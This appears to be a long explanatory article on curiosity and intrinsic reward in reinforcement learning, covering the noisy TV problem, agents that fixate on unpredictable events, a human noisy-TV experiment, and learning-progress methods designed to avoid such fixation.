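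Sutton illustrates the idea with a baby who moves from toy to toy and tries to make a sound happen again (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026). The example closely resembles the playroom, but an OaK agent would construct its own features instead of using a list of salient events. Tonuno writes in *Rich Sutton*, a blog summary of the 2025 talk, that any sufficiently interesting feature can become a subtask, which the agent pursues without giving up too much of the main reward.

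OaK would also discard what does not help. In the 2025 talk, Sutton proposed that the agent rank its features, create subtasks only for the highest-ranked ones, and track how useful everything has been. When options and models helped with planning, the agent would build more features of the same kind. But in 2022, Sutton and colleagues had written that the methods for judging usefulness in planning were "yet to be invented".

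This feedback would limit the number of surplus options, but the agent would still have to go through the first round of practice, because it cannot tell whether the option for shaking a rattle helps with planning until it has learned the option and its model. A strict rule would also discard some skills too early. The playroom agent was meant to learn skills for tasks that nobody had set yet, and such skills may look useless for a long time. A lenient rule would keep them, but it would also keep options that never become useful.

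Sutton's broader research plan rules out one way around this difficulty, the separate developmental and mature phases that Barto and Şimşek suggested. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), by Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, adopts the principle of temporal uniformity, under which the agent has no special training periods and rewards count equally at all times. An OaK agent would have to explore, practise and work on its main task throughout its life.

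Nobody has yet shown that the full design works at scale. In May 2026 Sutton said he could not present large examples, mainly because continual learning in neural networks is still unreliable. The networks may forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones. In July he left John Carmack's company Keen to start his own laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

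Other researchers select skills based on the structure of the world instead of how useful the skills are for a task. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns which parts of a game it can control and how the resulting situations connect. It derives options from that structure, then learns when to use them to earn reward. Restricting options to what the agent controls should exclude some useless ones, such as an option that depends on a moving enemy, but it would not exclude the playroom's light switch, which the agent controls perfectly.

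### How a good skill can prolong an old interest

Once the agent has learned an option well, it can stop practising and keep the skill. Stopping limits how much practice is wasted, but a good option can make stopping harder because it gives the agent an easy way back to the event.

In the light-switch calculation with γ = 0.99, the value of flicking was still about half of τ after 700 updates of each state. If a light-on option takes three steps, the planning update moves the value of the whole trip toward 0.99³ × 0.5τ, or about 0.49τ, without spreading it one step at a time. An agent across the room therefore has nearly as much reason to return to the switch as an agent beside it has to stay, and it can get there with a single decision.

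The option helps with one of the faults that Barto and Şimşek found, that the effect of intrinsic reward stays too close to the event. But it also spreads the outdated value that causes the other fault, persistence. Making the option reward-respecting would give the agent a route to the light that loses less reward along the way, but it would not remove the outdated value. The behaviour values, with whatever intrinsic reward they still contain, would determine how often the agent takes that route.

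## Events that never become predictable

In the calculations so far, a flick of the switch always turns on the same light, so the reward for the light fades, even if old values and a good option keep bringing the agent back. When chance affects an event, the reward may never fade, however long the agent practises. Whether it does depends on if chance changes how long the event takes or what it leads to.

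### Chance delays and chance outcomes

Suppose that the light switch is faulty and works only half the time. A failed flick changes nothing, so the agent can try again at once. Half of its flicks end the option in the lit room one step later, and the other half leave it where it started. The score P in the option model therefore settles where

P = 0.5 · γ + 0.5 · γ · P

With γ = 0.99, P is 0.98 and the reward for turning on the light falls to 0.02τ. The reward is this small because the agent can predict that the light will come on soon, even though it cannot predict which flick will work. It is twice the reward from a reliable switch after full habituation, but the agent receives it on only half of its flicks, so the average reward per flick is no higher.

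Now suppose the switch always works but turns on one of four coloured lamps at random. If the agent senses the colour, the event leads to four states, each a quarter of the time. Each score settles around γ/4, or about 0.25, so the agent keeps earning about 0.75τ per flick. More practice cannot lower this reward, because the model's predictions are already correct.

The table gives the average reward per occurrence after long practice, calculated from the 2004 formula with γ = 0.99.

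| Event | Lasting reward |
|---|---|
| Always works, one outcome | 0.01τ |
| Works half the time, one outcome | 0.02τ |
| Works one time in ten, one outcome | 0.09τ |
| Two outcomes, one nine times as likely as the other | 0.19τ |
| Two equally likely outcomes | 0.51τ |
| Four equally likely outcomes | 0.75τ |
| A different outcome every time | τ |

If the agent can light a random lamp at every step, an endless series of flicks is worth about 75τ, compared with τ for the ordinary light. When τ exceeds about 0.09R, where R is the extrinsic reward for each cry, lighting the lamps becomes a better choice than making the monkey cry. With the ordinary light, the threshold was about 6.7R. An intrinsic weight τ of 0.1R would therefore be very safe with the ordinary light but too high with the random lamps.

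The original playroom contains a random outcome of this kind. The agent turns on the music by pushing a block, which moves to a random neighbouring square, so the room can end up in one of several arrangements. But the agent senses only which objects are under its eye, hand and marker, so most of these arrangements look the same to it. Sensing more detail can make an event permanently interesting to an agent. If the designers had let this one sense the block's position, the reward for turning on the music would have stayed near 0.75τ when the block had four free squares around it.

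### Uncertainty that data can and cannot remove

Researchers distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience and can be reduced by collecting more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) attributes curious agents' fixation on noise to a reward that confuses the two. The playroom reward confuses them because a low score can mean either that the agent has rarely seen the event or that it has seen the event a thousand times and the result is random.

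Whether an event ever becomes predictable also depends on the agent. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too little data, random outcomes, a model that is too simple or lacks necessary information, and training that fails to find the best version of the model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. The last two can make an event that follows strict rules look random to an agent, however often it sees the event.

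Many later agents use a reward that grows more steeply with surprise than the playroom's. A common one is −log p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that even with a perfect model, the agent still receives an average reward equal to the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how random it is. In bits, this is 1 for a coin toss, 2 for the four lamps and about 4.9 for a screen that shows one of 30 pictures. The playroom reward can never exceed τ, but this one has no upper limit, so a television with more channels gives more reward.

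Limiting the reward would not solve the problem. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* (2026) contrasts such unlimited rewards with the inverted U that Berlyne proposed for people. A reward that peaked at moderate surprise would steer an agent away from a screen full of static, but it might favour the four lamps, which will always be moderately surprising.

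The problem is about as old as artificial curiosity. In 1991 Schmidhuber published one design that rewarded an agent for prediction errors and another that rewarded it for improving its predictions. The second design stops rewarding the agent for observing pure noise, because the agent cannot get better at predicting it. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner also rewarded improvement in 2007. Prediction error remained a popular reward partly because it takes little computation. According to Burda and colleagues, measures of improvement tend to require too much computation to use at scale.

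### A television in a maze

By 2018, researchers called this difficulty the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment. An agent searches a maze for something valuable, but it also has a remote control that switches a television to a random channel. Savinov and Lillicrap (2018), in *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the agent keeps changing channels even after seeing every show because it still cannot predict which one will come next.

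Burda and colleagues built this maze with nine rooms and started the agent in the one furthest from the goal. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing, and it received an extrinsic reward of 1 only when it reached the goal. Before the researchers added the television, an agent without curiosity did not find the goal in any run. Agents that also received reward for prediction errors usually learned to reach it every time.

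The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. They tested two kinds of curious agent, which tried to predict different features of the image. They wrote that the television "drastically slows down learning" for both, but in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

This result is milder than the thought experiment predicts, and later accounts have exaggerated it. Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues wrote in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) that the agent in this maze learns to "switch channels forever". The original experiment showed a long delay but did not establish that any agent would have stayed at the television forever. Burda and colleagues had built the maze to produce the problem because they had not seen it in their experiments with ordinary games.

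### Fixation without a television

Other experiments soon produced similar behaviour in worlds not designed to cause it. Savinov and colleagues trained agents in randomly generated 3D mazes, where the standard set of actions included firing a laser-like gadget that did not help the agent find the goal. An agent rewarded for surprise still learned to shoot at the walls until it ran out of ammunition.

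Savinov and Lillicrap explain that an agent could in theory predict the result of a shot at a wall, but that doing so seems to require more knowledge of physics than the agent has. The shots stayed surprising because the agent's model was too weak, not because their results were random.

The researchers also removed the goal and scored each agent by how much of the maze it covered, averaging over 30 runs. The agent rewarded for surprise scored 72, while an agent with no curiosity, which had nothing to learn from, scored 191. An agent rewarded for reaching views several steps away from any it remembered scored 475. The agent rewarded for surprise covered less of the maze as training went on.

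Taking away the gadget raised the surprise-driven agent's score only from 72 to 87, while the agent without curiosity scored 217. The researchers guessed from videos that the surprise-driven agent was staying close to walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the view most. If so, the agent had just found another source of surprise, and a designer could not solve the problem by banning a single action.

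In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that Burda and colleagues rewarded for errors in predicting the next image ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Near the boundary between the rooms, the agent therefore could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. The random repeats occur everywhere in the game, but at a boundary a single repeat can change the entire screen.

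The exploration bonus made this agent much worse at the game. Its final average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent without the bonus. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two other games, Private Eye and Pitfall. But noise does not always outweigh the benefit of exploring. In Venture, with the same random repeats, the surprise-driven agent scored 1,712 and the agent without a bonus scored 0.

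The same researchers also watched an agent that used random network distillation. The fixed network's output depends only on the current image, so the agent is never rewarded for failing to guess a random result. The agent reached 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge. But once it had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often spent its time around dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, moving in between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges.

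Burda and colleagues tentatively suggested that these states remained interesting because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The agent also had little to lose by dying, which may have contributed. Its estimate of future intrinsic reward continued past the end of a game, and it had already collected the extrinsic rewards it would otherwise have lost. The behaviour resembles fixation, but rarity probably causes it, so a reward that ignores random outcomes would not necessarily prevent it.

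### Noise that is present and noise the agent can switch on

In some of these cases the noise is there whatever the agent does, as with a television that is already on. Hou and colleagues call this state noise. They call it action-triggered noise when the agent produces it, for example by using the television's remote control.

In theory, noise that is equally present everywhere should not cause fixation. If it adds the same reward c to every step, it raises the value of every action by c/(1 − γ), and the agent still ranks the actions the same way. Noise in only one place can cause fixation, because the agent can get more reward by going there and staying. If the agent can produce noise by pressing a button, it can get that reward immediately, wherever it is.

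Savinov and colleagues tested both kinds by covering the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. Agents searched random mazes and received 10 points each time they reached the goal. The table gives average scores over 30 runs. The agent in the last column received a bonus, calculated from its true position, for each new square of floor it visited.

| What the television showed | No curiosity | Reward for surprise | Bonus for new squares |
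|---|---|---|---|
| No television | 27.0 | 23.8 | 56.7 |
| New random pixels at every step | 11.6 | 7.7 | 38.8 |
| New random pixels when the agent pressed a button | 9.8 | 7.6 | 39.3 |
| One of 30 pictures, chosen at random when the agent pressed a button | 8.5 | 6.9 | 37.4 |

With constant noise, the surprise-driven agent's score fell by 68 percent, but the score of the agent without curiosity also fell by 57 percent. The third agent, whose bonus did not depend on the image, lost almost a third of its score. Most of the loss therefore came from the difficulty of learning to navigate with noise filling a quarter of the view. Measuring only the surprise-driven agent would greatly overstate how much of the loss was due to curiosity.

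*End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation* describes a similar test in which a small square of random pixels changed at every step, regardless of what the agent did. The square reduced the performance of both a surprise-driven agent and one that relied on memory, but it affected the surprise-driven agent more.

In the Savinov test, a button made almost no difference to the surprise-driven agent, which scored 7.6 with it and 7.7 without it. Hou and colleagues found a clearer difference in a 3D maze of three rooms with 2,176 states. In one version, a wall of the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph instead of the maze whenever it chose to do nothing. Most existing exploration methods covered less of the maze when noise was present, and did particularly badly when the agent could trigger it.

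The two setups differ in more than the trigger. The noisy wall filled part of the view in one room, while the photograph replaced the whole view anywhere in the maze. An agent that chooses to do nothing also stands still, so it covers less ground even if the photographs do not affect its learning.

Hou and colleagues' test with a simulated car in a valley has the same weakness. They gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. Agents using six existing methods covered between 33 and 86 percent fewer of the car's possible positions and speeds than they did without this control. Every agent that used the control lost driving time, which explains some of the drop in coverage but not why the drops differed so much between agents. Coverage fell most, from 91 to 13 percent, for an agent rewarded for prediction errors.

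In the Atari game Space Invaders, the method that had scored highest without noise saw its score fall to zero when idle actions produced random photographs. The agent had two extra idle actions for this purpose, so it could trigger the noise without giving up any useful move. Tests of whether a new reward is safe from noise should therefore include noise the agent can trigger.

### A noisy room on the way to a goal

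*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested noise that an agent could seek out but not control. The agent was placed in a square maze of four rooms, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. In one of the other two rooms, the agent's observation included an extra number, drawn at random from 0 to 11 at every step. This number was zero everywhere else.

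One study compared two agents. The first was goal-conditioned, meaning its designers gave it a description of the state it should reach. It received no reward and moved toward states that its learned representation placed close to the goal. When it explored a place without finding the goal, the representation of that place shifted away from the goal's, so the agent went elsewhere. The second agent received a task reward and a curiosity reward based on random network distillation.

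The curious agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as the goal-conditioned agent, and this continued after it had found the goal. Random network distillation does not require the agent to predict the random number, so it removes the reward for failing to do so. But each new value still produces an observation the agent has rarely seen, so the random number can remain a source of novelty.

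The researchers also divided the maze into cells and measured how many each agent visited in training. The random number increased the total from 121 cells to 371, so two thirds of them existed only because of the noise. The curious agent visited 91 percent of the cells and the goal-conditioned agent 36 percent. Without the noise, the curious agent visited 82 percent and the goal-conditioned agent 90 percent, so the goal-conditioned agent's low figure does not reflect a general tendency to explore less.

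The noise did little harm to task performance, lowering the curious agent's success rate by about 11 percent and the goal-conditioned agent's by about 8 percent. The extra time in the noisy room is therefore better evidence of wasted effort than of failure. Because the agents differed in their whole method of learning, the ratio between their times does not measure the effect of curiosity alone.

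Goal-conditioned agents can instead be distracted by something useless that their representation places close to the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues altered the representation of one patch of the maze to match the goal's. The agent, which was not attracted by noise, then visited the patch far more often and frequently detoured through it, even when it went on to reach the real goal.

### People and random pictures

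Many researchers had assumed that people do not have this problem, since people don't watch static for hours. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, using a task modelled on the noisy TV. Participants saw a picture with three disks below it and clicked a disk to move to another picture. They had to find a goal picture five times.

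The task had 61 states, each represented by a picture. Six formed a path to the goals, two were traps that sent people back to the start of the path, and three were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. The other 50 formed the random part. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a random picture in this part. From there, two disks led to other random pictures in the same part, and the third always led back to the path.

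Participants knew there were three goals, but the researchers arranged the task so that everyone would reach the same goal every time, and assigned its value at random. People who found the 4-franc goal had nothing better to find, while those who found the 2-franc goal had good reason to keep searching.

Of the 57 people analyzed, those with less valuable goals searched longer after their first success and spent a larger share of their time in the random part. But some people with the 4-franc goal also kept going to the random part. The 2-franc group's searches did not get shorter over the last four rounds, although an ideal learner would have worked out the structure and explored less.

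Poor memory is an unlikely explanation. At the end, the researchers asked participants to draw the connections between some of the pictures. Thirty of the 57 participants correctly drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal, and at least three quarters of the 57 drew any given link in it.

The evidence for fixation comes mainly from the 4-franc group, which had only 17 people in the analysis. The researchers excluded four participants who took more than three times their group's average number of actions after the first round, because they considered this a sign of inattention. Three of the four came from the 4-franc group. If these people were absorbed by the random pictures, the published figures understate the effect. But extra clicks cost participants no money, so the experiment does not show how much people would give up to keep exploring.

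Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared computer models of the participants' choices. A model in which people seek novelty fitted most participants better than models in which they seek information or surprise. Novelty here means how rarely a person has seen a picture. Someone who spends half the time in the random part sees each of its 50 pictures about 1 percent of the time and each of the other eight non-goal pictures about 6 percent. The random pictures therefore stay relatively novel even when there is nothing left to learn about how they are connected.

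*Novelty is not surprise*, an earlier study, also found that novelty explained people's exploration better than surprise did, in a task without random outcomes. This makes people's behaviour look more like that of the agent that kept returning to skulls than that of the one that moved between two rooms. But the models only summarise behaviour, and the best one predicted a little over 40 percent of choices in the first round, when guessing would get 33 percent right, and over 60 percent by the last round.

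The researchers stress that their participants could act on the noise, as if changing channels, rather than just watch a flickering screen. They compare the task to endless scrolling on social media. The assumption that people ignore static may therefore be correct only for noise that they cannot switch on themselves.

Other evidence suggests that people do track what they can learn. According to Hou and colleagues, a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues showed that people prefer to observe what teaches them most, and Hou and colleagues based their method on that study. Both findings may be right, because people looking for money may explore differently from people free to look at whatever they like. Modirshanechi and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to exploration without a reward.

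## Rewarding learning instead of surprise

One way to stop an agent from fixating on noise is to reward a fall in its prediction error instead of the error itself. If eₙ is the agent's average error on an event after n encounters, the nth encounter earns

rₙ = eₙ₋₁ − eₙ

Researchers call this quantity learning progress. Suppose an agent can press three buttons. The first turns on a light that the agent already predicts perfectly. The second always plays the same tune, which is new to the agent. The agent's prediction error for the tune starts at 1, and each playing removes a tenth of the error that remains. The third button tosses a coin, and the agent's average error stays at 0.5 however often it presses the button.

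| Event | Reward for error, first press | Reward for error, 100 presses | Reward for progress, first press | Reward for progress, 100 presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New tune | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error prefers the tune at first, but the coin brings more reward from the eighth press on. An agent rewarded for progress has no reason to toss the coin, and it gradually loses interest in the tune. Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, compares this to babies and scientists, who lose interest both in what they can predict and in what they expect to "remain unpredictable despite some effort".

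### Why a finite lesson brings a finite reward

Progress rewards limit themselves because they add up to the total improvement:

(e₀ − e₁) + (e₁ − e₂) + … + (eₙ₋₁ − eₙ) = e₀ − eₙ

Every error between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Since an error cannot fall below zero, the agent can never earn more than e₀ from the event, which is 1 for the tune. Forgetting does not help either. If the error rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent loses 0.3, and relearning only wins that back. (With discounting the cancellation is approximate, because a later loss counts for less than an earlier gain.)

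The argument fails if the agent counts only its gains, because each round of forgetting and relearning then brings another 0.3. Noise also adds reward. Suppose the agent's estimate of its progress on the coin is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the designer replaces negative values with zero, the average reward is about 0.04 per toss, so 100 tosses bring about four times as much reward as the whole tune. *Subjective functions* (2025) describes related rewards that depend on the size of an error in predicted reward but not its sign. An agent with such a reward may pursue goals that turn out worse than it expected.

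The terms of the sum also fail to cancel if the error changes while the agent is not measuring it. Many designs compare the error just before and just after training on an event. If the network forgets the event while it trains on something else, the agent is not penalized for the rise in error, but it is rewarded for reducing the error again when it returns to the event.

A less obvious problem arises when the agent measures progress on the same observation it has just learned from. For example, an agent might predict coin tosses, with heads coded as 1 and tails as 0, starting from a prediction of 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1. If the coin lands heads, the prediction moves to 0.55, the error for heads falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the agent receives a reward of 0.05. If the next toss is tails, the prediction moves from 0.55 to 0.495 and the agent receives a reward of 0.055. Yet its average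 error over both outcomes is still 0.5. Measured progress for this simple learner is always a tenth of the error, so the designer is still rewarding surprise, but at a lower rate.

### From a confidence network to a robot on a play mat

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an agent meant to spend little time on parts of the world that it already models well or cannot learn to model better. One module predicts how the world will react. A second, the confidence module, learns to predict the first module's error, and the agent's reward is the change in that prediction after each update. Because the confidence module learns slowly from many errors, a single lucky outcome has little effect on it. The agent also loses reward when the first module's predictions become less reliable, as the summation argument requires.

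He tested the design in a world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. In the best case, the model's error on the predictable reactions fell ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where it could still improve.

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) applied the idea to a physical robot. They warned that a robot that seeks prediction errors might keep running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce, which would be useless and possibly dangerous. They included the work of Barto's group among these error-seeking designs.

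They also saw a problem with measuring progress over time. Suppose a robot's error is 0.8 when it practises gripping and 0.2 when it watches a person. If it switches from gripping to watching, its error drops by 0.6 although it has learned nothing. A robot that measures progress by comparing its latest error with its previous one may therefore seek out changes of activity.

Their solution, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only within similar situations. The robot starts by treating all its experience as one region. When a region holds too many examples, the robot splits it in two, choosing the split that makes the outcomes within each half as uniform as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. The robot computes progress as

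progress = (average error 15 predictions ago) − (average error now)

Each average covers about 25 predictions in that region. If the errors vary independently, averaging reduces the random variation in the estimate to less than a sixth of what comparing two single errors would give.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that reacted to sound. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. One range of sounds made the toy move at random, another made it stop, and a third made it jump to the robot. After about 250 random steps, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump, which kept the distance close to zero. Once it could predict this, it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, when the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds. It rarely chose the sounds that made the toy move at random.

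Over 100 runs, the curious robot learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. In a typical run, the random robot was ahead for the first 3,000 actions because the curious one was still focused on the easy sounds. The final errors in that run were close, about 0.09 and 0.096, so the clearer benefit was speed.

In the physical experiment, Oudeyer and colleagues put an AIBO, the robot dog that Soni and Singh also used, on a baby's play mat with toys it could bite, hit or only look at. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg, or crouch and bite. It could sense whether an object was in view, in its mouth or swinging in front of it. It received no reward for biting or hitting a toy.

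In the run described in detail, the robot began with random actions. It then spent a while just moving its head, and later went through periods of biting in all directions and of swinging its leg without looking at anything in particular. Next it looked around one of the toys, learning how the toy moved in and out of view. After that, it repeatedly bit the toy it could bite, and later hit the one it could hit. The robot kept at each activity for a while and then moved on to another without anyone telling it to stop.

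Because each run took hours, the researchers built a simulation from several thousand of the robot's recorded actions and ran it 200 times. The simulated robot went through a period of repeated successful biting in every run and a period of repeated successful hitting in 78 percent of runs. The full sequence, from looking through clumsy attempts to successful ones, appeared in 34 percent. The researchers did not run an error-seeking robot on the mat for comparison, so the experiment shows that a progress-driven robot moves on, but not how much longer another design would have stayed.

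The robot was also protected from fixation because it chose each action for the immediate progress it expected. It did not learn long-term values, so outdated values could not keep it at an old activity. This was practical because every toy came to rest before the robot's next action. An agent that needs fourteen steps to make a toy monkey cry out cannot choose actions this way. If it learns long-term values, they can again lag behind the rewards, and Barto and Şimşek's 2005 reward for improving option models did distract their agent later in learning.

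### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that see through a camera. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two neural networks. The dynamics network predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The error network predicts how large the dynamics network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the difference:

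r = g(o, a) − log(current mean squared error)

Here g(o, a) is the error network's estimate of the earlier log error for observation o and action a. If the estimate is log 0.08 and the current error is 0.04, the agent earns log 2, or about 0.69. For the coin, the two terms are equal on average, so the average reward is zero.

The agent stores its recent errors in a fixed-size queue and earns no intrinsic reward until the queue is full. It then updates both networks at regular intervals. The error network always learns from errors made before the latest update, so it stays one version behind the other network.

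A simpler design would keep the old dynamics network and compare its error with the new one's. Hou and colleagues prove that this can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something, since a single earlier model may happen to fit the new observation well. If the design instead uses an average over earlier models, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, and is zero only when the agent has gained none, under assumptions that include normally distributed noise. This lower bound keeps the reward from being too small for what the agent learned, but a designer worried about fixation would also want an upper bound.

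The logarithm weakens the summation argument. A fall in error from 0.0008 to 0.0004 earns the same reward as a fall from 0.08 to 0.04, so the total reward, log(e₀/eₙ), grows without limit if the error keeps approaching zero. In practice, a network's error levels off, which limits the total. The agent can also repeat an event between updates and earn the same reward each time, because neither network changes until the next update.

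In a test with handwritten digits, one image always led to a copy of itself and another led to a random digit. The reward for learning fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. With a method that predicts noise and subtracts it, this took about 400 steps, and the random digits earned more reward for a time. A third method, which rewards an observation for differing from those the agent remembers, never stopped rewarding the random digits.

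In the 3D maze, the agent covered 1,434 of the 2,176 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the random photographs, the best result in each case. Without noise, it covered about 1,269, slightly fewer than the 1,276 covered by the best competing agent.

In a simulation of a car in a valley, the progress-driven agent explored less than four rivals when there was no noise, covering 76.5 percent of the possible positions and speeds while they covered between 82 and 91 percent. With noise that the agent could trigger, its coverage fell only to 67 percent, which put it in the lead. The runner-up, which measures disagreement among several models, reached 61 percent. Each figure comes from five runs that varied considerably, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the progress-driven agent's coverage dropped much less than that of the other methods.

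The method also did best in four of six comparisons in Atari games. In Space Invaders, the random photographs lowered its score by only 3.9 percent. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent began to earn meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while the rival methods needed more than 40 million. Its intrinsic reward declined as it ran out of things to learn, then jumped around 20 million steps when it entered a part of the game it had not seen.

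### A grid that is half noise

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a broader measure of progress, the model's improvement after each update on everything the agent has experienced so far. A reward based on this measure would penalize the agent for forgetting, but computing it requires running the model over the whole history at every step.

They simplify it by rearranging the sum. For each past visit, the error after one update is also the error before the next, so these terms cancel in pairs. What remains is the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training. The cancellation is exact only without discounting. The agent cannot know its final error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it:

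r = (error before the update) − (critic's estimate of the final error)

The critic learns from the error that remains after each update. Its task is easier than predicting the observation itself, because it only has to learn how hard each observation is to predict.

The result measures what the agent still has to learn rather than what it has just learned. In the button example, an accurate critic would give a reward of 1 instead of 0.1 the first time the tune plays, and about 10 in total over all playings. The total is still finite because the error falls quickly. If the error after n playings were proportional to 1/n, the rewards would add up without limit, even though each one would eventually be tiny.

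Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell displays a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half always displays the same pattern, while each cell in the right half displays a new random one on every visit. The best guess for a random pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, so the error for a random pattern cannot fall below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent starts on the random side and takes 35,000 steps. The table gives averages over five runs.

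| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error in the learnable half | Share of late training spent there |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Improvement after one update | 2.94 | 32% |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 59% |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1% |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 | 53% |
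| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 71% |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

The error-driven agent moved into the random half and learned almost nothing about the other half. The agent rewarded for improvement after one update did worse than random movement. Its reward has the flaw from the coin example, because the agent measures improvement on the observation it has just trained on. Bhaskara and Wang also replaced negative rewards with zero, which can turn noise into reward. They did the same in their own method, but its critic averages over many visits, so there is less noise to begin with.

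The critic came within 5 percent of the true noise level for the random cells after 400 steps, long before the model had learned the left half. If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the agent fixates on that cell briefly, and each visit gives the critic more data to correct its estimate, until the reward disappears.

The time agents spent in the learnable half explains only part of the results. The agent rewarded for rare cells spent more time there than the agent that moved at random, but learned far less. An agent whose critic kept a separate estimate for each cell spent only 32 percent of late training there, yet reduced its error to 1.91. Random movement also worked unusually well because the grid has no walls and the agent starts beside the half it can learn.

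### Looking for progress inside the model

Changes in error are an imperfect measure of learning. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) point out that a network's error may stay flat for a long time before dropping suddenly, or rise temporarily before it improves. A reward for reducing error would be zero during the flat stretch and negative during the rise, so the agent might abandon a task just before learning it.

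They measure changes in the network's parameters instead, an option Schmidhuber mentioned in 1991. Each example pushes every parameter up or down. The method keeps a running average of recent pushes, called momentum, and gives a high reward to examples that strongly push parameters that have recently been pushed in a consistent direction. Pushes of +1, +1, +1 build up momentum, while pushes of +1, −1, +1, −1, which are typical of noise, largely cancel out.

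The researchers tested this method on four groups of images whose labels were 0, 50, 67 and 75 percent random. An agent rewarded for prediction error favoured the noisiest group. The researchers' agent divided its attention almost evenly, so it was no longer drawn to noise but had not learned to avoid it either. When all the labels were learnable, their agent began with the groups it was learning fastest, but it learned no faster overall than an agent that sampled every class equally. In four multi-room MiniGrid tasks, the method restored the exploration that agents rewarded for prediction error lost when observations were unpredictable.

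The reward is never negative, because the method counts pushes both along and against the current direction. The summation argument therefore gives no upper limit on the total reward an agent can collect.

### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Another approach leaves prediction error as the reward but subtracts the part that comes from chance. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, gave the agent's network two outputs, a prediction of the next observation and a prediction of its variance, which measures how far the outcome usually lies from the prediction. The reward is

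r = (squared error) − η · (predicted variance)

where η sets how much to subtract. For the coin, the squared error is always 0.25. Once the network predicts a variance of 0.25, the reward is zero with η = 1. During training, a high predicted variance reduces the penalty for errors but carries a penalty of its own, so the network cannot simply call everything random.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, separates error due to chance from error due to a model that is too simple. But the network's second output learns to match whatever error remains, so it includes both kinds. This is useful because it should also remove the reward for events that follow rules the agent cannot learn, such as shots at a wall.

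Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested their agent in MiniGrid worlds with four and six rooms, where one otherwise useless action filled about half the agent's view with random values. The agent explored almost as well with this "television" as without it, but an ordinary error-driven agent reached far fewer states.

The researchers also tested two methods that many in the field had thought immune to noise. Random network distillation explored well until they added the television, then did poorly. The other method trains several models and rewards the agent when their predictions disagree. In theory, all the models should learn the same average for a random event and stop disagreeing. This worked in MiniGrid, but the method failed in Mario and Space Invaders when an extra action produced random photographs. It did much worse in Mario when the action produced random pixels. The researchers suggest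 that such methods fail when the trap can produce many new observations. The models may agree about pictures they have trained on often enough, but the agent keeps finding new ones.

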